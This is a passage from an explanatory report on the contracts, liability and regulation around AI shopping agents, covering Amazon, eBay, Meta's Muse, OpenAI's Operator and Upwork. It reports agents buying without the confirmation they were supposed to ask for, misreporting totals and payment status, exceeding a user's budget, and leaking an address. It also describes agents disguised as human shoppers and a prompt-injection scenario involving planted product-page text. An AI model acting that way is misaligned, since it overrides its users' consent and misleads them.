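Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the contract with its shoppers, covers any software that "takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. Such an agent must put the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request, and must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It may not solve CAPTCHAs, imitate the speed of human typing or get around a block, and it must leave if Amazon asks it to. Amazon can limit any agent's access at its sole discretion. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, an entry from a terms-tracking service, shows the same clause in place on 11 August 2026, about six weeks before the block.

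The clause does not ban agents from making purchases or expressly confine them to public pages, although Cooley described such a limit in its account of the Perplexity case. Amazon could impose that limit under its general power to restrict access. An agent that identified itself could apparently shop until Amazon objected, but Muse had not identified itself, and Amazon had objected.

Businesses that sell through Amazon accept a different contract, the Business Solutions Agreement. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026) announced that agents must identify themselves as automated systems, comply with a new Agent Policy and stop using Amazon's services on request. Sellers who kept selling after that date accepted the change.

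Many sellers already relied on automated software, and some could not tell whether the new rules covered it. One used a program to collect orders and send tracking numbers back to Amazon. Another paid a service to claim refunds that Amazon owed on goods in its warehouses. According to PPC Land, the announcement set no threshold for when a program counts as an agent. If Amazon interprets "agent" as broadly in the seller agreement as in its *Conditions of Use*, the term could cover both tools.

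eBay published its new user agreement on 20 January 2026, and it took effect for existing users a month later. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, prints the old and new clauses side by side. The old clause already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" unless eBay had given express permission. The new one names "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" (LLM stands for large language model) as examples. It also names "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

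The clause bans buy-for-me agents and LLM-driven bots whether or not anyone reviews the order, because the words about human review apply only to the last example. An agent like Muse is therefore not exempt just because it asks its user to approve each purchase, and the general ban on automated means would cover it anyway.

| | Amazon's contract with shoppers | Amazon's contract with sellers | eBay's user agreement |
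|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts it | Anyone who uses the store | Businesses that sell through Amazon | Buyers and sellers |
| Starting point | Agents may enter if they follow the rules | Agents may enter if they follow the rules | No agents without express permission |
| Must an agent identify itself? | Yes, by name, in every request | Yes, as an automated system | The clause doesn't ask for it |
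| Does the user's approval of an order help? | The clause doesn't mention it | The announcement doesn't mention it | No |
| Can the company refuse a particular agent? | Yes, at its sole discretion | Yes, on request | Yes, by withholding permission |

Amazon's and eBay's rules differ less in practice than on paper, because Amazon can refuse an agent that has followed every rule and eBay makes exceptions. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* reports that eBay became a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator agent in early 2025. According to CX Network, eBay's robots.txt file excludes every automated agent except Google's shopping bot from its shopping-cart pages. eBay told CX Network that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply safeguards and usage limits.

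### The customer's account as the nearest remedy

When Muse shops on Amazon, the customer is clearly bound by Amazon's conditions, because she opened the account and agreed to them. Those conditions make her responsible for everything that happens in the account. Amazon can cancel her orders or close her account at its sole discretion, without having to prove in court that she broke a rule.

Losing an Amazon account would be a heavy penalty for a longtime customer who had used a popular app. The account holds her reviews, order history and saved addresses, and the same conditions cover Amazon's video service and Kindle app. She would probably have to contest the closure alone. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026) reports that since 14 August Amazon has required individual arbitration instead of lawsuits, after 60 days of negotiation, with an exception for small claims. A computer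 wrote that summary and no person checked it, so it is weaker evidence than the contract itself.

Amazon has good reason not to close customers' accounts for using Muse, because it would lose their business. Blocking Muse costs Amazon less and still lets those customers shop for themselves. But a block works only on agents that Amazon can recognise, which gives developers a reason to make their agents look like human shoppers.

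Amazon has more control over the tools that its sellers use. Many connect through an official interface, and their developers register with Amazon to use it. PPC Land reports that developers who had not given Amazon valid payment details were due to lose their connection in February 2026. Amazon could presumably cut off a misbehaving tool in the same way, without punishing the seller.

### Claims against the developer

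Amazon wrote its conditions to cover more than the customer. The rules on agents apply to anyone who uses, enables or causes the deployment of an agent in the store, a description that fits Meta. The customer also agrees on behalf of "others who use any Amazon Service under your account". But Meta isn't bound by a clause just because it fits the description, and a customer has no authority to sign contracts for Meta.

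Amazon would need to show that Meta accepted the terms by its own conduct. US courts have sometimes found that a company accepted a site's terms by using the site while knowing them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held Verio, a web-hosting company, to terms it had never clicked to accept. Verio had used automated software to collect data from Register.com every day and admitted it knew the terms.

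Meta certainly knows Amazon's rules by now, but it could argue, as the Ninth Circuit held for Perplexity, that the customer is the one using the store. Because Muse's browser runs on a machine that Meta provides, this argument would be weaker than Perplexity's, and Amazon might also have a claim under the CFAA.

Amazon could avoid the question of acceptance by suing for interference with contract. It would argue that Meta knew about Amazon's agreement with its customers and deliberately led them to break it. The popup and the request to withdraw would help to prove that Meta knew. Amazon would still have to prove that the breaches caused it a loss, which may be difficult when each breach is also a sale.

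eBay once won an order against a bot with an older legal theory, trespass to another's property. In 2000 a federal court in California barred Bidder's Edge, a site that compared auctions, from sending automated queries to eBay's servers. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court required proof that the intrusion damaged the computer or impaired its working. An agent buying a single kettle burdens the server about as much as a person would, so this claim looks weak unless agents arrive in enormous numbers. In September, according to Digital Trends, Amazon declined to comment on possible legal action against Meta.

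### Retailers that work with Muse

Mint reports that Walmart, Best Buy and the shop-software company Shopify have made agreements with Meta. In these partnerships the retailer and Meta build a connector. At Walmart, Muse can fill a basket and pay, according to Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta’s Muse AI goes shopping?*. Muse reached Australia on 17 November 2026 with four partners, including the online retailer Kogan, whose founder, Ruslan Kogan, expects to gain from shoppers who compare prices. A shop that competes mainly on price has more to gain from an agent than one that earns money from what customers see while browsing.

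A partnership does not guarantee that purchases go through. Reuters gave Muse $200 in November and asked it to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, a partner cosmetics chain, then bought from Sephora, another partner. Ulta said its automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests. Meta called it "inaccurate" to say that Ulta was blocking Muse. Both accounts could be true if Ulta's management had approved Muse but nobody had set up the security software to let it through.

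Muse also failed to get past a login requirement at Walmart, and it could not scan Target's site for suggestions. Target did not tell Reuters whether it blocks agents. Amazon and eBay have decided to refuse agents, but a failed purchase alone doesn't show that a shop has done so. Upwork has chosen to accept agents through its connector.

### Security, service and the delivery-app comparison

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app. She argued that agents that buy from other businesses, like apps that deliver from restaurants, should operate openly and respect each business's decision about whether to take part. She also mentioned online travel agencies and airlines.

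A restaurant that accepts orders through an app knows who is sending them and has someone to complain to when they go wrong. Amazon, however, can't inspect how Muse stores passwords or test Sentinel, and a breach at Meta could expose many Amazon accounts at once. Amazon can reasonably want assurances before it lets in an agent used by millions of people, but this is an argument for setting conditions rather than refusing access. A connector with limited permissions would meet much of the concern, because Muse would no longer need a password to the whole account.

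On service, Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Jolyen (2026), in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration*, adds that if Muse ordered the wrong thing, the complaints could go to Amazon. The Reuters test offers some evidence that agents shop imperfectly. Muse set itself a $60 limit for athletic shoes and then suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after Reuters prompted it to raise the limit, though both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60.

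Kelly Slessor, who runs an Australian AI company, told Inside Retail that an agent could also miss a bargain. In her example, two shops sell the same trainers, but one is cheaper only with a discount code shown in a banner on its homepage. If the agent can't read the banner, it recommends the more expensive pair. The customer pays more, and the cheaper shop loses a sale without learning why.

These failures give shops a reason to build better ways for agents to buy, but they are a poor reason to refuse agents, because people also miss discount codes and order the wrong size. A customer who dislikes Muse's choices can reject them before paying.

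### Buy for Me

Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, that shops on other companies' sites. Introduced in April 2025, it shows brands' products in the Amazon app and buys them from the brands' websites for the customer, even if the brand doesn't sell on Amazon. According to Morton, small businesses object that Amazon uses their product data without consent, and that this causes problems with prices, delivery and buyers' trust. A seller who replied to Amazon's announcement of its seller rules made the same objection, accusing Amazon of listing other sites' products "against the wishes of us sellers" while forbidding sellers to scrape even their own listings.

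Amazon says that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out. If so, it meets two of the rules Amazon applies to other agents, neither of which Muse met. But the opt-out helps only businesses that know Amazon has listed them. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, and a small brand that discovered Buy for Me through an unexpected order could make the same complaint about Amazon.

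The delivery-app comparison suits Buy for Me better than Muse. A delivery app shows a restaurant's menu to its own customers and passes on their orders, much as Amazon shows a brand's products in its app. Muse works in the customer's existing account with the shop, so it is more like a person she sends to the restaurant with her order. Since 2021, California has required delivery apps to get a restaurant's express agreement before taking orders for its food, which is a stricter standard than Amazon's practice of letting brands opt out.

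*eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, from the trade publication EcommerceBytes, gives Buy for Me as an example of what eBay now prohibits, though eBay did not single out any agent in its email or agreement. Morton found no sign that Buy for Me was taking products from other marketplaces at the time.

### Whether an agent should inherit its user's access

Pattison and colleagues' principle that an authorised agent exercises an entitlement its user already holds directly challenges these bans. Under it, Amazon could still require identification from Muse, limit how fast it loads pages and turn away an agent that leaked passwords. But Amazon would find it harder to justify blocking a careful agent that identified itself.

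Under Amazon's contract, which already excludes agents that Amazon has not approved, the customer has no wider right for Muse to inherit. But Pattison and colleagues are proposing what the rules ought to be, which raises the question of why a shop's preference should override the customer's. A refusal matters little to a shopper who wants a kettle, because she can take Muse to Walmart. It matters more if she needs to arrange a return or change a delivery through her existing account. It matters most if she has a disability that makes the site's pages hard to use and relies on an agent to work them.

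The principle is also less persuasive when the agent's developer has its own commercial interests. Muse carries no advertising, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, according to a Meta executive, the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta took commissions from some shops, it would have a reason to send customers to them. A right of access based on the customer's wishes would then also serve Meta's interests, and Amazon could fairly ask Meta to disclose the commissions.

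### The money at stake

Advertising brings in almost a tenth of Amazon's annual revenue, according to the Indonesian outlet JawaPos (*Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse*, 2026). Brands pay to appear near the top of Amazon's search results, which a customer who shops through Muse may never see. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that outside agents had not caused the weaker-than-expected advertising sales in the third quarter, so the threat to Amazon's advertising seems to be mostly in the future.

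Amazon would also prefer shoppers to use its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Jassy said that the assistant's US users spend 50% more per order than other customers. People who already spend more may just be more likely to use it, but either way Amazon has a motive to keep them using it.

Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the two companies were in talks, with advertising and search as the key issues. The security complaints may still have been genuine, because a connector could settle many of them and the companies would still need to negotiate how to divide revenue. The talks show that Amazon's refusal is conditional. Jassy had said a week earlier that outside agents would have to offer a good customer experience and a "fair exchange of value". Meta could meet the second condition by sharing revenue or showing Amazon's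 adverts in Muse. Customers who use Muse to avoid sponsored results might then regain access to the store but still see adverts.

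## A grocery order nobody confirmed: who answers for an agent's purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked a preview of OpenAI's Operator, one of the first consumer agents, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought a dozen eggs through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43 without asking him, according to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Fowler could reconstruct only some of what happened and found no clear reason for the purchase.

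Fowler had signed Operator in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them. This also let it use the credit cards saved there, which he didn't think about at the time. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and he was also charged for delivery, service fees, a tip, priority handling and a 25-cent bag. Operator understated the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

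OpenAI said that Operator should ask the user before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that his was not the only such case.

Agents still make costly mistakes with payments. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* concerns a hotel booking that a reporter gave to Muse in September 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written summary published without human review, Muse reported that a payment had failed when it had gone through, and had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the reporter $408 plus taxes and fees.

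### Who could have stopped the egg order

| | What they probably knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler, the principal | He had asked for a search, and learned of the order from his card app | Stayed at the computer, or removed his saved cards |
| OpenAI, the developer | Its systems held his instruction and carried out each step | Made the order impossible without his approval |
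| Instacart, the platform | A signed-in customer had completed a checkout | Shown the full total more clearly, or asked for the card's security code |
| The grocery shop, the merchant | Someone wanted a dozen eggs | Almost nothing |
| The card issuer | A grocery service had charged a customer's card a small sum | Asked him to approve the payment, instead of alerting him afterwards |

OpenAI had the best chance to prevent the purchase, because only its systems held both the instruction and the order. But retailers' contracts tend to make the customer responsible. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target changed its terms on 22 March to cover Google's Gemini agent. If a customer authorises the agent to act, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". Target still accepts returns under its usual policy. NDTV Profit's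 *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports that Best Buy also makes customers responsible for what their agents do, and Upwork has a similar clause for its users.

Developers promise rather little. Under its UK terms, for example, Meta must use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, but it acknowledges that Muse may be inaccurate or may not complete an action as intended, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). A customer would therefore have to show that Meta was careless, which is harder than showing that Muse bought the wrong thing.

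A few payment companies offer more protection. American Express says it will protect eligible customers from charges "related to AI agent error" when they use specified agents, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*. NDTV Profit reports that Stripe covers certain purchases made through its Link wallet. JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, has restricted outside agents from operating on its customers' accounts.

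### Whether the customer has made a contract

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer an electronic transaction without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. So the order wasn't void just because Fowler didn't know about it.

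Instacart would still have to show that the order was Fowler's act. Under UETA's official comments, a program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. Fowler could reply that Operator was OpenAI's tool, since OpenAI built and ran it, and that he had used it only to search. The Ninth Circuit's view that a customer accesses Amazon through Perplexity's Assistant counts against his argument, although it concerned a hacking law. The UETA comments also anticipate programs that act autonomously, and they leave courts free to adapt UETA's definition of such programs.

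The law might treat a human shopper differently. If Fowler had sent an assistant to compare prices and she had bought the eggs, he could say that she had no authority to buy. The shop could answer that she had apparent authority, meaning that he had led it to believe she could buy for him. Only a person can be an agent in this legal sense, so a court would have to decide whether to apply these rules to software by analogy.

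UETA also has a rule for errors. It lets an individual cancel an order that he placed by mistake while dealing with a seller's software, if:

- the software gave him no chance to prevent or correct the mistake
- he told the seller promptly once he discovered it
- he took reasonable steps to return the goods
- he had not used them or benefited from them.

The rule suits a person who types 100 instead of 1 on a site with no review page. It fits an agent's mistake poorly because the individual must have made the error himself. A customer could argue that if the agent's purchase counts as his act, its mistake should count as his error. That seems fair, but he would probably still lose if the checkout displayed the order before the agent confirmed it. A shop can't remove this rule through its terms, so a customer who met all four conditions could rely on it despite a clause like Target's.

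If the rule doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. A court may release a buyer from a contract based on a serious mistake if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Instacart had no reason to suspect that an order for a dozen eggs was a mistake. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A seller that receives such an order from a household has more reason to suspect a mistake.

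### Whether the payment was unauthorised

Fowler paid by credit card. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The law firm Goodwin says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that this definition is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that goes beyond what its user allowed.

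*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) supports that reading. A company gave a pilot a fuel card for its own flights, and he also used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it. Fowler's position was slightly better, since he gave Operator his logins for a search and overlooked the saved cards. But the shop saw a signed-in customer paying with his usual card. Fowler also received the eggs, and a use that benefits the cardholder doesn't count as unauthorised.

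The rules for debit cards and bank accounts are stricter on the consumer. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when they exceed what the consumer intended. The consumer can end this presumption by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but only for later payments.

Both sets of rules refer to a "person" who makes the payment, and neither reading of that word helps Fowler much. If Operator is only a tool, nobody but Fowler used his card. If OpenAI is the person, Fowler had given its system access to his account.

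A credit card customer can also dispute a charge for goods that never came or were not as agreed, but the eggs matched the order. Another federal rule lets cardholders make the same claims against the bank that they have against the shop, but usually only for purchases of more than $50, and the eggs cost less than that.

Fowler could still have asked his bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling these disputes, the customer's bank decides whether to refund the payment, and the shop's bank passes the cost on to the shop. A successful dispute would probably have moved Fowler's loss to Instacart. OpenAI would have paid nothing unless Fowler or Instacart had made a separate claim against it.

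Banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING now warn that a customer may have to pay when an authorised agent misunderstands an instruction, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-security company, advises giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. This caps the possible loss, but the customer gives up credit card protections for the weaker ones that cover bank accounts.

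### What British regulators expect

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

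The guidance is mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers, such as a shop whose agent handles refunds. Media Drum World notes that the guidance doesn't directly settle what happens when a person's own assistant misreads an instruction. But it includes a similar case, in which a company uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The CMA expects the results to be accurate and to match what the customer asked for. Fowler wanted much the same service from Operator, which bought expensive eggs and reported the wrong total.

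When Muse reached Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers of personal agents must explain the risks and give users easy control over how much the agent does alone. Their terms must not contain "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the CMA. The CMA's requirements would make it harder for a developer to advertise an agent as safe with money and then disclaim its mistakes in the small print, but they don't specify who refunds a particular order.

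Payment law gives British customers some extra protection. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that a bank must generally refund a payment made without a required identity check, such as approval in the customer's banking app. Small online payments are often exempt from these checks, so a British customer in Fowler's position might not have benefited. Downes, writing for the consumer group Which? in *I'm a consumer rights expert*, says the need for "active consent" at the point of sale had largely kept fully autonomous shopping agents out of the UK.

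On 30 October, the CMA and three other regulators published a joint statement on personal agents, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It says businesses should consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). The law has left the question of responsibility open. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four regulators, has also asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liability they would take on, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

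### If the agent exceeds its instruction

In Fowler's case, the contract and the payment would probably both stand, so his best claim would be against OpenAI, whose own safeguard required a confirmation he never gave. He might argue that OpenAI had broken a promise or misled its customers, but few people would sue over $31.43. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026) reports that, at a conference in June 2026, a policy executive at the financial-data company Akoya still described liability for shopping agents as unsolved.

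A user may also fail to state a limit he takes for granted. Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News, citing the New York Times, names the agent's developer as Tasklet, whose founder said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Unless Heyneman had set a budget, his claim against the developer would be weaker than Fowler's. The sum is large enough to justify a dispute, but an organiser who offered the place in good faith would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

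### If the agent misreads the page

In the same round of tests, Operator told Fowler that it had found an Internet plan for $13 a month. The page offered $13 off his current bill, and Operator had missed the minus sign. Visa tested 22 AI models as shopping agents, and they failed in about 43% of runs, according to NDTV Profit. More than half of the failures, or over a fifth of all runs, involved buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. Visa is building its own payment controls for agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed.

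If the page was clear, the customer is likely to bear the loss, as he would if he had misread it himself. In Britain he can often avoid the question of fault, because consumers have 14 days to cancel most online purchases for any reason. That right would cover a wrongly chosen kettle but not the eggs or the hotel room, since it excludes perishable food and accommodation for specific dates.

If the page hid unavoidable fees, the shop may have broken pricing law, and the customer's complaint would be against the shop rather than the agent. The case is harder when people can understand the page but agents can't. The test in consumer law is generally whether a page would mislead an average consumer. No settled rule requires a shop to make its prices clear to software, and it would be harsh to blame a shop for a minus sign that any customer could see.

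### If the agent obeys text planted by a seller

Suppose a seller hides an instruction in a product page, and the agent obeys it by choosing the seller's $40 eggs over a $6 carton. The customer has a good case for cancelling the contract. The seller deliberately caused the mistake, so it can't claim to have relied innocently on the order. If the seller disappears or refuses a refund, the customer has to turn to his bank or the developer.

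The bank's liability is less certain. Britain requires banks to reimburse many people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters by bank transfer. Oxford Law Blogs points out that if the fraudster deceives an agent instead, the payment may still be legally authorised even though the consumer exercised no meaningful judgement. The reason for reimbursing victims seems just as strong in that case, but the scheme was designed for cases where a person is deceived.

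The answer would change if the planted text made the agent reveal the card number. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder who spoke to CBS News, gives the example of a fake shop whose page tells the agent to paste in the card number. A thief who later uses the number has no authority to use it, so those purchases are unauthorised and the $50 cap applies.

The customer also has to prove what happened, and the seller can delete the injected text in seconds. Fortune (2026) explains that a shop may recognise an agent's provider but not the particular agent, while the payment service may label the same customer differently. Even after an investigator matches those records, they may not show that the user approved the purchase. The developer probably has the best evidence, in the pages its agent read, but the customer may want to sue the developer. Prompt injection is so widely known that a developer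 would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. It is still unsettled whether the developer owes the customer compensation for failing to stop one.

### What confirmation before payment can prevent

Fowler had only wanted a price, so a confirmation request would have saved him $31. OpenAI had built that step, but Operator skipped it. The company's statement mentions scenarios "where the model should default to asking", which suggests that the decision to ask was left partly to the model. A confirmation step works better if the agent can't place an order without it.

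The value of approval also depends on what the customer sees. If Operator had asked for approval, it might have quoted $19.68, and Fowler could have agreed to a price almost $12 too low. An agent manipulated by planted text could describe a purchase just as misleadingly. The customer would be safer if the total and the seller's name came straight from the checkout or the payment service. In the hotel case, approval might not have prevented the second booking, because a reporter who believed the first payment had failed would have had good reason to try again.

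Approval can also weaken the customer's legal position. As Media Drum World notes, someone who taps yes on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers. This is reasonable if she saw an accurate summary, but much less so if the agent's summary was wrong.

Meta says every purchase through Muse needs a separate approval, even at a shop the user has already connected (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). But people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. A customer who has approved 50 correct grocery orders is unlikely to check the 51st carefully, and she may welcome any setting that turns off the prompts.

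Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, chose such a setting when he let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse accepted a low offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Robb first said he had never approved this. After reviewing the records with Meta, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" for automatic messages to buyers, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. The message template included the address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer. His case involved a sale and a single broad permission, so it isn't direct evidence of careless tapping at a checkout, but it shows how one approval can cover much more than the user has in mind.

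A spending limit requires less attention from the customer. Shortly before Muse reached Britain, an agent bought nine mini pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA-supervised trial. Media Drum World reports that the agent worked under a mandate, agreed with Lloyds Bank, that capped spending per transaction and per month, and that it never received the account's security details. A similar limit of $25 would have stopped Fowler's order even though Operator did not ask him first. It would not have stopped Operator from buying $20 eggs, so a customer who wants only a price comparison is better off giving the agent no means to pay.

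## Upwork's rules for agents that act in a user's account

Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers for work such as design, programming and data analysis. It lets agents act in a user's account through a connector, but a person must accept contracts and release payments on Upwork's site. Amazon and eBay, by contrast, refuse most outside agents.

Agents were trying to use Upwork before it offered them a connector. In March, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) that a small number of agents were trying to open accounts and post jobs, without much success. By August, when Upwork opened the connector to everyone, agents were also "attempting to log into Upwork on their users’ behalf", according to another executive, Peter Sanborn (Upwork, 2026). The connector lets Upwork limit what such agents can do.

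Upwork also has less to lose from agents than Amazon does. It charges freelancers a fee on what they invoice, so it still earns that fee when a client hires through an agent. But Amazon's advertising depends on shoppers looking at its pages.

Upwork released an app for ChatGPT in April 2026 and one for Anthropic's Claude in June. At the June launch, Upwork (2026) said that Claude could suggest freelancers and start a job post, and that the client would then go to Upwork to hire. At the end of June, the company began an invitation-only beta of a broader connector. On 10 August, it made the connector available to every client and freelancer, through any AI tool that supports the Model Context Protocol.

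### The beta terms

The terms for the beta took effect on 30 June. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026), an entry from the terms-tracking service, recorded them the next day. They sort an agent's actions into three groups:

- **Reading.** The agent may search for jobs and view profiles without asking.
- **Drafting for confirmation.** The agent may prepare a proposal, message, job post or invitation, and the user confirms it before it takes effect.
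- **Binding steps.** The agent may not sign a contract or move money. The user has to do this while logged in to Upwork.

Anything an agent writes for other Upwork users to see must carry a standard label saying that an agent wrote it, and the agent's user may not remove or hide the label. Users are responsible for everything their agents do, as if they had done it themselves. They can withdraw an agent's access at any time on a settings page, and Upwork can remove them from the beta at its sole discretion.

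ConductAtlas' summaries differ on whether the user must confirm drafts. The one above says that the user does. ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta Outputs License to Upwork* says that agents can draft proposals, job posts and messages "without per-action confirmation". A third summary, from ConductAtlas (2026), groups drafting with reading, and lists submitting a proposal or posting a job among the actions that need confirmation. All three can be right if an agent may write a draft freely but needs approval to send it. The connector worked this way by late November, when Upwork's help page for Claude told users that they approve a draft "before anything is sent or published". The help page describes the product rather than the contract, but it makes this by far the most likely reading of the terms.

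According to ConductAtlas, the contract holds the user responsible even for an action he never confirmed. Applying for a job also uses up Connects, the tokens freelancers buy from Upwork, whether or not the freelancer approved the proposal. So a freelancer whose agent skipped the confirmation, as Operator did with the eggs, would apparently have to pay for the application and stand by its contents.

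These summaries should be read with some caution. The one in ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, a later entry, is machine-written and unchecked, like the summary of Amazon's conditions. ConductAtlas also withdrew the Upwork clauses it had published, including 11 whose quoted words it could not find in any of its copies. ConductAtlas' *MCP Beta user liability capped at $10* had quoted a clause limiting Upwork's total liability for the beta to $10. That limit would matter a great deal to a user with a faulty agent, but it is best treated as unconfirmed.

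### Later versions

Upwork revised the beta terms effective 7 July, and ConductAtlas recorded the new version on 8 July. The revision numbered the sections but did not change the substance. Users still own what their agents write, as if they had written it themselves, and still may not misrepresent it.

Upwork changed its general terms again on 20 July, and that version was still in force when ConductAtlas last captured the terms on 21 October. A contract now binds both sides once either accepts an offer through the platform, so accepting an offer is the natural step to reserve for a person.

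It is less clear whether the label is still in use. The beta terms apply until a user accepts replacement terms, and Upwork has since opened the connector to everyone. Its help pages for Claude and ChatGPT explain the approvals in detail but don't mention a label. Upwork may still add one automatically, or it may have dropped the requirement when the beta ended.

### One job, from posting to payment

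Suppose a shop owner who uses ChatGPT wants weekly reports on customer complaints, and a freelance data analyst who uses Claude is looking for work. The steps below follow Upwork's help page for Claude and its page for ChatGPT.

| Step | What the agent does | What its user does | What the other party sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job post | ChatGPT drafts the description and budget | The owner approves it in the chat | A job post from the owner |
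| Search | Claude looks for jobs that match the analyst's profile | Nothing | Nothing, even if she saves or hides the job |
| Proposal | Claude drafts it and shows the cost in Connects | The analyst approves it in the chat | A proposal from the analyst |
| Message | Claude drafts a reply, once the owner has written first | The analyst approves it in the chat | A message from the analyst |
| Offer | ChatGPT fills in the rate, milestones and dates | The owner finishes and sends it on Upwork's site | An offer from the owner |
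| Contract | Claude shows her the terms | The analyst accepts on Upwork's site | An accepted contract |
| Deposit | ChatGPT sets up a milestone, a stage of the work with its own payment | The owner pays the money into escrow on Upwork's site | A funded milestone |
| Delivery | Claude submits the report with a note | The analyst approves it in the chat | The report and the note |
| Payment | ChatGPT shows him the milestone | The owner releases the money on Upwork's site | A payment |

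Under the beta terms, the job post, the proposal and the message would each carry the AI label as well.

Approvals in the chat are a weaker safeguard than steps on Upwork's site. When the owner approves his job post, ChatGPT publishes it without sending him to Upwork. Upwork presumably learns of his approval only from ChatGPT, so it relies on ChatGPT to have asked him and shown him the right text. Upwork doesn't have to rely on ChatGPT for a step the owner completes on Upwork's own page, so a spending mistake like Operator's would be much harder to make there.

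Upwork mostly requires the right steps to be completed on its site. These include offers, milestone payments and changes to the weekly limit on an hourly contract. Including the limit makes sense because raising it lets a freelancer bill for more hours. But the rules protect pending payments better than a freelancer's expected income. A client can end a contract from the chat, which could cost the freelancer far more than one milestone.

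Clients have good reason to check a payment before they release it. According to ConductAtlas, Upwork's terms give clients no general right to a refund once a freelancer's fee has gone through, and forbid them to ask their bank to reverse it. Disputes with Upwork go to individual arbitration. Upwork offers its services for business purposes only, so a client may not have the consumer protections available to someone whose agent makes a mistaken personal purchase.

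The people in this example may read very little of what they send each other. Upwork suggests that clients ask their agent to "summarize proposals as they arrive". If the owner did this, ChatGPT would condense the proposal that Claude wrote for the analyst, and he might turn her down without reading any of the text she approved. He would learn that an agent had written the proposal only if the summary mentioned the label.

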